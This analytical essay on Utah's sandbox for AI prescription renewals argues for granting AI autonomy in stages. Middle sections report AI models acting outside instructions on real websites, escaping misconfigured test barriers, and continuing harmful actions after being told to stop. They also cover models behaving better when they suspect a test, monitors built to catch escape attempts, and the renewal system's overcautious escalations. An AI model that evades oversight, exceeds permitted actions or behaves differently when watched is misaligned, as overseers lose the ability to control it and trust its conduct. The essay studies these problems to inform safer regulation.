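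A patient running out of a drug such as amlodipine, a common blood pressure medicine, creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The system reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to change the dose or start the patient on a new drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4.

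The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not strict, since the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for patients taking certain blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, all of which were on the list.

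The system must pass a case to a doctor if the facts conflict, the case is complex or the drug may be causing harm. For example, a doctor would take over if Surescripts showed that the teacher's dose had changed since she got her bottle. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and her pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor.

Doctronic reports to the Office every month on how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with the system. It also reports complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which also ends the relief.

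### Three phases, one new permission

The signed agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Under this plan, Doctronic's system gains autonomy only once, in phase two, when it may send a renewal to a pharmacy before any doctor has seen it. Phase three adds no new action but removes most of the later checks. If the system wrongly renewed the teacher's amlodipine in phase two, a doctor would have a chance to notice, though perhaps after the teacher had taken some of the pills. In phase three, the chance that a routine check would include her case is at most one in 10.

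Press accounts describe the phases differently from the signed text. Dinsmore put the first threshold at 250 renewals for each drug class, and the state has since adopted a similar rule. According to the Office's FAQ, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves.

The other discrepancy is about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. In the signed agreement, sampling doesn't start until phase three, and the FAQ's list of changes to the contract doesn't include an earlier start. Phase two therefore probably still requires review of every case.

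The new threshold fixes a serious weakness in the old one. The first 250 patients might have wanted mostly allergy pills and vitamins, and the system could then have started renewing blood thinners by itself without a doctor ever having checked how it handled one. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, the whole list can't reach phase two until Doctronic has filled at least 2,250 prescriptions.

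### Benchmarks without numbers

For phase one, the agreement requires "benchmarks" for three measures: the share of requests the system approves, the concordance rate and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. It also sets a sample size and names the Office as the authority that decides whether the system advances. An exit criterion also needs a threshold, but the agreement sets none for any of the measures, so the Office could promote the system with a concordance rate of 99% or 80%.

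The FAQ describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual condition for lighter checks in clinical trials of AI, but its list of changes to Doctronic's contract doesn't include such a rate. The Office does expect companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it, so the public would see the standard only after the Office had applied it.

There was also little evidence from before the trial for setting a pass mark. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and its patients had new complaints rather than prescriptions to renew. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, credits the trial with meaningful safeguards but also points to the limited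 evidence from before deployment, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, shown below as numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the system did | What the doctor thought | Requests per 1,000 |
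|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor (28%) | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
| | Found this overcautious (31%) | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases. More than half of the disagreements were about the system being too cautious, which takes up patients' time and makes more work for doctors but is unlikely to result in a dangerous prescription. The Office welcomed this overcaution in a new system.

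A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually approved the renewal. After this review, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. About 22 of every 1,000 requests were recommended for renewal but approved by neither doctor.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor reviewed only the disputed cases, which could only raise the score. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and objected to 5% of them, or about 33, both doctors would have approved only 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86%.

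A fairer comparison for the system's concordance rate would be how often two doctors agree. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, the reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree among themselves. If so, much of the 9% may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The slides don't give the doctors' own rate of agreement, so outsiders can't check this.

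Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. If it came from 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer wants to reach phase two. The Office has begun an independent review, which is the right response.

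An independent reviewer who reads the same files won't catch every problem, though. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the teacher had fainted twice that month and the system never asked about it, a doctor reading her file would probably approve the renewal too. Their shared mistake would count as a success in the concordance rate. To find such cases, a doctor could interview a random sample of patients from scratch and compare the answers with the system's notes.

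There is less evidence on harm. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analyses rated disagreements between the system and doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office concluded that the guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely. The Office didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits either, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

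Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, because many of its escalations were overcautious. That might spare patients some needless delays, but a less cautious system would probably also fail to escalate some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed it should hand over. The current results might not apply to the tuned version, so the Office would need new ones.

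### How much a clean record proves

As with Pennyworth's 300 customers, a clean record can't rule out rare errors. If doctors check the first 250 cases and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one case in 83. At that rate, the chance of seeing no serious error in 250 cases is (1 − 0.012)^250, or about 5%.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
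|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Whether 0.24% would be acceptable also depends on how often human doctors make serious errors when renewing prescriptions. The Office acknowledges in its memorandum that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited.

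Phase three would add evidence slowly. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 5% to 10% of them, doctors would need two and a half to five years to check 30,000. The FAQ's current rules limit a trial in Utah to three years.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong. The signed agreement counted patients, but the new threshold counts prescriptions. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, and cases from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 143 independent cases. Finding no errors would then be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.1%.

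A single rate for all drugs can also hide a dangerous drug. The 1,250 cases, spread over 190 drugs, average fewer than seven per drug.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the trial's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

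The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the trial already met the ordinary standard of care. They pointed out that the board's role is advisory and invited it to review the concordance rates with them. They also suggested that the board had sidestepped the open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

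The state medical board had the better argument about consultation. Doctronic's own proposal, which is part of the agreement, promised to share the results with the board, so the signatories knew the board had an interest in the trial. The state has since conceded much of this point. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals before approval.

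The state's reply on suspension was reasonable for phase one, when the system could not issue a renewal alone. But it doesn't support moving to phase two, because it relies on a check that phase two removes. In its own letter about that next step, the American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, argued that concordance rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently.

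Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected that renewals often need individual judgement, for instance when laboratory work is overdue. Good practice does include such judgement, but ordinary practice is often less careful. The Office's memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests with limited review of each. Utah's pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. An AI system that asked the teacher eight sets of questions might be more thorough than either the doctor or the pharmacist. But the pharmacist's power covers emergencies, whereas Doctronic's system could renew the same drug several times before the teacher had to see a clinician.

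### Records, riskier drugs and a $200 limit

The Office wrote the memorandum on 6 May, about two weeks after the exchange of letters, to decide whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that the teacher collected her pills, but not that her last blood test was abnormal or that a hospital told her to stop taking them.

The memorandum acknowledges that such records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's system handles. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage rather than require patients to share their records or book a free video appointment on the first or second visit, and record the reason if they decline. The Office worried that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. These patients have the most to gain from easy renewals, though they are also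 the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a bad renewal.

The Office again cited doctors' review of every renewal in phase one as one of its reasons. A soft rule is easier to defend while doctors are doing that review. Once a group of drugs reaches phase two, the Office could require records or a recent appointment.

The memorandum also proposes tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would get a 30-day supply at first and would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It has since removed both that drug and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, leaving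 190 drugs.

The Office also found a problem in Doctronic's public terms of service. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but the terms denied liability for malpractice and capped any claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a wrong renewal had put the teacher in hospital, Doctronic could have cited those terms in court. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the FAQ, companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves.

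Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided who is responsible, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Once phase two begins, the named prescriber may never have seen the patient's file. The FAQ tells patients that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, but the Division has promised not to enforce some of them against a doctor whose only involvement in a renewal is being named as the prescriber.

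### Still in phase one when last reported

Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on the May results. The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. The signed agreement let Doctronic request one extension of up to a year, and the FAQ now allows up to two. The FAQ already covers the trials Utah approved in October, but it announces neither an extension for Doctronic nor a move to phase two. Under the FAQ, any continuation requires a decision by the Office.

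If the Office let the agreement lapse during phase one, patients might notice little, because Doctronic's licensed doctors could keep approving renewals. In phase two, Doctronic would have to find doctors to approve every renewal in advance again.

### Pass marks in the later trials

Legion Health's trial covers renewals of some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Unlike Doctronic's trial, Legion's sets minimum concordance rates. TechRepublic reports that the rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which a clinician reviews before renewals are issued, and 99% for the next 1,000, which clinicians review afterwards.

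Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. At the 91% agreement rate from its first five months, Doctronic would have had about 22. The 98% threshold could be too high for an honest trial. If two psychiatrists agree on only 95% of renewals, a system as good as either of them would usually fail unless the reviewers deferred to it or the company counted disagreements generously. Legion's cases may be simple enough that doctors nearly always agree, but the state should measure that agreement before relying on the threshold.

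In October 2026 Utah approved three more trials. They cover acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. This time the state included outside evaluators from the start (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

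Nolla Health's acne trial is Utah's first in which an AI system writes initial prescriptions. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and only to adults with milder acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription.

To move to the next phase, Nolla needs a concordance rate of at least 95% over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that must always block a prescription or send it to a doctor. This is a better design than a concordance rate alone because it allows some disagreement about which cream to use but no failure to flag a pregnancy. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

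Even the rule on hard stops is a reliable test only if enough patients meet one. If only 20 of Nolla's first 300 patients met a hard stop and the system caught all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of such patients in the future.

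## The argument for widening AI autonomy through sandboxes, premise by premise

Utah plans to let Doctronic's system send renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them, once doctors have checked enough of its earlier decisions. The argument for widening the autonomy of other AI systems in the same way has five premises:

1. The law forbids the system to take the action alone unless an authority permits it.
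2. The system's autonomy divides into permissions that the authority can grant separately.
3. The limits on the trial hold.
4. The system's conduct in the trial predicts its conduct afterwards.
5. The authority can refuse permission and can take it back.

If all five premises are true, an authority can add one action at a time to those a system may take alone, using evidence from a trial whose worst outcome it could tolerate. Each premise can fail separately. For example, a company that faces no ban has little reason to enter a trial, and a trial whose limits don't hold may cause the harm it was supposed to contain.

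Three cases test the premises. The first is Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions. The second is Florin, a hypothetical app that pays household bills and is allowed to spend up to £200 a month for each customer. The third is an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. This agent does research inside an AI company, where it thinks up experiments, writes the code for them and runs them on the company's chips.

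Research agents may already be speeding up AI development substantially. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

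### Who has proposed permission in steps

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role each leaves to the user. The levels would apply to Florin as follows.

| Level | User's role | What Florin would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Look up a bill when the customer asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work with the customer, who can take over any bill |
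| 3 | Consultant | Plan the month's payments and ask for the customer's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Do everything alone except large payments and problems it can't solve, which go to the customer |
| 5 | Observer | Pay every bill alone, while the customer can only read the log or switch it off |

A developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before each step. Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level. The body would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment.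 If any of these changed, the certificate would have to be renewed.

Such a certificate could confirm that Florin stops to ask before large payments, but a sandbox trial would still have to test whether Florin gets the small ones right.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, describes rules for raising and lowering an agent's autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then proposes outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone. To move up, it needs a recorded human approval, and the rate at which people correct its work must be below a set threshold and lower than it was three batches earlier. If a reliable quality score is available, enough outputs must also pass it. When quality falls, the system moves the skill back to an earlier stage without waiting for a person.

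The formula as written requires an agent's correction rate to fall, so an agent whose drafts never need correcting would never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent whose true rate stays at 2% would meet the requirement by luck about 40% of the time in batches of 100. The company's small pilot tested output quality, as scored by another AI model, but not the promotion rule.

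In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Shajari argues that an agent's permission should shrink or grow as the evidence for it changes. A trading agent approved for calm markets might lose its right to trade alone during a crash, even though nobody had changed the agent. Shajari tested the mechanism on a simulated broker and claims only that it works in that one field. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four broader stages, from agents that only recommend to agents that act within audited limits, and also makes moving between stages depend on demonstrated reliability.

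These designs are for developers and the companies that use agents. The AI Growth Lab that the British government proposed in 2025 came closer to giving a regulator the same kind of control. According to *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, a note by the law firm RPC, each participant would have had a tailored licence setting out its permitted activities, risk thresholds, reporting duties and audits.

None of these sources makes the five-premise argument. Feng and colleagues propose certificates instead of supervised trials on the public, Weber and Taneja describe promotion within an organization, and the Growth Lab's licences would have relaxed existing legal requirements. The claim that regulators could use sandboxes to decide how much AI systems do alone is an inference from such ideas and the record of sandboxes in finance and medicine. The judgements about the three cases are also inferences.

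### The law forbids the action by default

Utah ordinarily lets only licensed professionals authorize prescription renewals, so Doctronic needed the state's permission for its trial. The state could therefore ask for safeguards and evidence in return, and Doctronic accepted monthly reports, a restricted list of drugs and checks by doctors. If the trial goes badly, the state can let the agreement end, and the ordinary law will apply again.

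Whether a firm needs the FCA's permission to use Florin depends partly on whose money it moves. A firm that moves other people's money as a business usually needs permission, and the FCA could attach conditions to it. A company that used the same software to pay its own suppliers would need no licence, because it would be spending its own money. Some applicants to the FCA's innovation services want to use AI to help businesses with payment processes, so the FCA may learn of some agents of this kind but not others.

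Other laws still apply to the unlicensed agent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, says existing rules on matters such as safety, fairness and consumer protection continue to cover AI agents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Rules like these can make a company pay for harm after it happens. Most don't require the company to get approval before it lets software act alone, so a sandbox would have no approval to replace.

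The research agent usually needs no licence, because a company can run experiments on its own computers without a regulator's permission, whether a person or an AI agent designs them. The company could enter a sandbox for the advice, but the regulator would have no rule to relax.

The EU AI Act has exemptions for research, which might seem to explain this gap. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) sets out three provisions that could apply.

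- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company's general-purpose model probably wouldn't qualify, because using such a model for research doesn't mean that someone built it only for research.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This would cover most work on the new model that the agent is helping to build. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.
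- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

The Act may still cover the agent itself despite these exemptions. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, a company can put a system into service by using it for its own purposes. A research agent that staff rely on every day might therefore be in service, even if the model it helps build is still exempt.

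Even if the EU repealed all three exemptions, the company would still not need permission to let its agent start an experiment. AI research isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act generally imposes duties on providers rather than requiring them to get licences. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't forbid them to use those models for research.

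Lawmakers could create the missing prohibition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorize the release of potentially high-risk frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. If the tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, safeguards or training. This "release gate" would give regulators a permission to grant, but it wouldn't cover the research agent's work, which happens before release. The proposal also allows for tests during training, but tests alone wouldn't require anyone to approve the agent's experiments.

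The research agent could be put in a sandbox only if a law forbade something it does inside the company, such as starting a training run above a certain size without a person's approval. The ban would need narrow wording, because a rule against "AI doing AI research" might cover a programmer who lets a model fix a typo, and the regulator would spend its time exempting harmless work.

A company can also make the rule itself and lift it in steps. This may work well, because the company controls the agent's access to its chips and can act faster than any regulator. But the company could also drop the rule as soon as a competitor got ahead. A regulator could prevent that only if the law gave it a say in the decision.

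### Autonomy divides into separate permissions

Software makes it easy to grant narrow permissions. Florin might be allowed to pay the customer's existing water company up to £50 but not to add a new payee. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription but not change the dose. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, lists what a permission should specify: the accounts, data, tools and counterparties the agent may deal with, the limits on its actions and resources, how long the permission lasts, and what would end it.

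A critic could object that nobody knows how to measure autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and that rules may therefore treat very different agents alike. This would be a serious problem for a law that referred to "level 3 agents".

It matters less if autonomy is a set of permitted actions, because no scale is needed then. Shajari compares limits such as spending caps in the same way as actions. If Florin is newly allowed to cancel subscriptions but its spending cap falls to £100, the old and new versions can't be ranked by autonomy. The authority would have to judge the trade-off on its merits.

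Permissions also interact, which is a harder problem. Florin might be trusted to pay existing suppliers and, after a separate trial, to switch the customer to a cheaper energy company. With both permissions, Florin can choose a new company and then pay it, a combination neither trial tested. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of permissions, and adding one more creates 20 new pairs. Small actions can also add up, since a £50 limit on each payment doesn't prevent ten payments of £50.

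For this reason, *AI-GRACE* says the decision to deploy an agent should cover its permissions as a whole, including simultaneous or sequential actions and their total exposure. A staged trial can cover much of this if Florin keeps its old permissions while it tests the new one. The 20 new pairs could then occur during the trial, though rare combinations might not. The regulator could set those up with test accounts.

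The research agent's permissions are much harder to divide up this way. Permission to write and run code is a single item on the list, but with an internet connection it may let the agent send messages, fill in forms or download data. Leaving "send email" off the list achieves little if the agent can write a program that sends email.

The company would do better to divide the permission by what the agent can use. The agent might have no internet connection, no access to the company's most valuable models and a budget of 100 chip-hours per experiment. Feng and colleagues distinguish "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has, from "autonomy", which depends on how much it involves the user. An agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised for weeks and do very little harm. The company could therefore allow more unsupervised work at first by limiting the agent's tools, then restore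 them one at a time.

### The limits hold

Florin's spending cap could be very secure if the software could reach only a separate account into which each customer moves £200 a month, as in the safer design for Pennyworth. This would protect customers' other savings, but it would not help a customer whose £200 went to a fraudster instead of the electricity company.

Other limits rely on the system following instructions, and advanced models don't always do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how the company's Claude models took actions on real websites that they shouldn't have taken during tests and internal work. These included submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had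 minimal real-world impact.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a more serious incident in July 2026. Models it was testing for cybersecurity skills took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, though no real-world harm resulted. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

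Neither incident happened in a regulatory sandbox, and both involved models with far more freedom than a bill-paying app needs. But they count against any trial that protects outsiders only by telling the agent to leave them alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the most serious actions in AISI's incident. When AISI later simulated the incident, the model carried on in three of 25 runs despite instructions to stop in the notes it was working from (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

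Better barriers are the obvious answer, and there is some evidence that they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the monitor detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent tests and found no case in which a model isolated with its standard tools had broken through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find that staff had set up some barriers wrongly and that models had used the gaps, though without compromising anything outside.

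The evidence comes from the company's own review, but it suggests checking the settings, because a well-designed barrier can still fail if someone forgets one. If a trial depends on 50 settings, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Anthropic has specialists for this work, while a start-up like Florin might have one busy engineer. A regulator should therefore have someone try to break the limits with dummy accounts before the first customer joins.

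Technical and regulatory sandboxes have mostly developed separately, although a trial of an agent needs both. *KNOX* (2026) tries to combine them in a hardware-assisted regulatory sandbox for generative models. It criticizes earlier work on regulatory sandboxes for discussing policy without a concrete implementation. The sandbox is also meant to check what an agent does against the meaning of a regulation, as well as against a fixed list of forbidden commands. This would help enforce a rule such as "don't mislead customers", which no list of commands can capture, but the checker could misread the regulation.

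In one respect, the research agent is easier to contain than Florin, which has to deal with real suppliers, because the company could cut the research agent off from the internet entirely. But if the agent writes faulty training code and the company uses it to train its next model, millions of people may eventually use a product with the fault. Limiting the agent's connections wouldn't limit that harm, so people or independent tests would have to check the code before the company used it.

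### Conduct in the trial predicts later conduct

This premise is most plausible for prescription renewals. The system asks similar questions about the same drugs before and after doctors stop checking renewals in advance, and blood pressure patients next spring will probably resemble this winter's. If doctors check enough cases properly, past renewals should be good evidence of how future ones will go.

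One difficulty is that some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios that tested whether they would act outside their instructions. Newer Anthropic models went outside their instructions much less often than Mythos 5. But they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore couldn't confidently attribute the newer models' better conduct to better alignment.

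XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, but their own statements are closer than that suggests. In a separate simulated replay, Anthropic also found that newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at concerning rates. It was cautious about applying this result to the real world.

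Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases but in only 0.1% of the cases it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90% of tests. The regulator would see misbehavior in about 0.29% of test cases, a seventh of the real rate. Testing 100,000 cases instead of 1,000 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to a real person. A regulator who found signs of test awareness therefore wouldn't automatically know whether to be more or less worried.

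Asking the model what it would do doesn't help much. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in replays of the AISI incident, and six of them often continued the harmful action in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. An exit interview with the research agent might therefore reassure the company but reveal little about how the agent behaves in the middle of a long task.

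A live trial has an advantage over a simulation here because the patient really wants the pills and the electricity bill is real, so there is nothing fake for the system to notice. It might still notice the supervision, for example if every request in the first phase carried a label saying that a doctor would review it. The operator can avoid this by giving the system the same instructions and tools in every phase, and by choosing cases for review without telling it which ones.

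The regulator can also measure whether supervision changes what Florin proposes. Once Florin may make some payments alone, the regulator could randomly choose 500 payments that need the customer's approval and 500 that don't, and have auditors check what Florin proposed in both groups. If the auditors found one bad payment in the first group and ten in the second, luck alone would produce a gap that wide only about 1% of the time. This comparison isn't possible while a person approves every payment, which is a good reason to make the first unsupervised step very small.

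For Doctronic's system, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger worry than behaving differently when observed, because its narrow task leaves it little room to do so. The research agent, at the other extreme, works on long, open-ended tasks and may have read about how companies test models or even helped design the tests. The company should therefore rely less on the agent's good conduct in trials and more on barriers that would hold if that conduct changed.

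### A verdict on last year's system

Even a perfect trial is a test of one version of a system, and AI is changing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found for METR that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. If the trend continues, the length of tasks models can complete will grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/3.6) during a trial of *T* months.

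| Trial | Length | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Early FCA tests | 6 months | About 3 times |
| First term of Doctronic's agreement | 12 months | About 10 times |
| Australia's sandbox exemption | 24 months | About 100 times |
| Longest trial under Utah's current rules | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when a 12-month trial began, they could complete ten-hour tasks by the end. The last two rows extend the trend a long way, so they work better as a warning about long trials than as forecasts.

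The trend also covers largely software tasks with answers that can be checked. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A tenfold increase in the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't make it ten times better at renewing a prescription, or ten times more dangerous when it does so.

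A year-old verdict can still be correct for the version that was tested, so the operator could keep using that version. This would suit Doctronic fairly well, since asking a patient about amlodipine hasn't become much harder and a newer model might add little. It becomes less practical if the supplier stops running the old model or charges much more for it.

But the world around Florin would keep changing even if its software didn't. Fraudsters would have better AI every few months, and a fake invoice that would have been rare during the trial might become common. Shajari distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. Last year's fraud tests on Florin could have been done perfectly and still not apply this year.

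If the operator switches to a new model, the old verdict loses much of its value, even if the new model is more capable. A weaker system may have a clean record because it couldn't do the harmful thing. In the scenarios run by Järviniemi and colleagues, three of the models, including Mythos 5, sometimes stopped short of the forbidden action, and in those runs they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. A more capable model might get past those obstacles, and the researchers warn that forbidden actions could become more frequent as abilities improve. Of the three old trials, the research agent's is the least useful, because the company wants the new model precisely for what the old one couldn't do.

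Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would have to be renewed when the model changes, though minor updates could go through faster. If a supplier replaced its model every four months and each renewal took a 12-month trial, the supplier would have released three new models by the time the first trial ended. The company using them would always have to run either an outdated model or one that had not completed its trial.

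The solution is to identify which findings still apply after the change. If Florin's account can hold only £200, that limit applies to any model. Findings about how well the company handles complaints, and how often customers can't find a bill, also still apply. Findings about Florin's own conduct don't carry over, so the regulator could test that part again by giving the new version 3,000 past bills, without letting it pay them, and comparing its proposals with the old version's. This might take only hours. A short live trial with the old, smaller spending cap could then reveal problems that past bills can't, such as the new version responding badly to a supplier who argues with it.

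The quick method also has a weakness, because the 3,000 bills include only situations that the old Florin got into. A more capable version might negotiate with suppliers or open a new account to get a discount, and the old records wouldn't show whether it did so sensibly. Changing the model and the permissions at different times is therefore safest. If both change together and something goes wrong, the regulator won't know which change caused the problem.

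EU sandboxes may not suit repeated trials of this kind. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that the draft rules admitted only systems not yet on the market. A provider could return with a new version only if it counted as a new system, which it might not.

### The authority can refuse and take back permission

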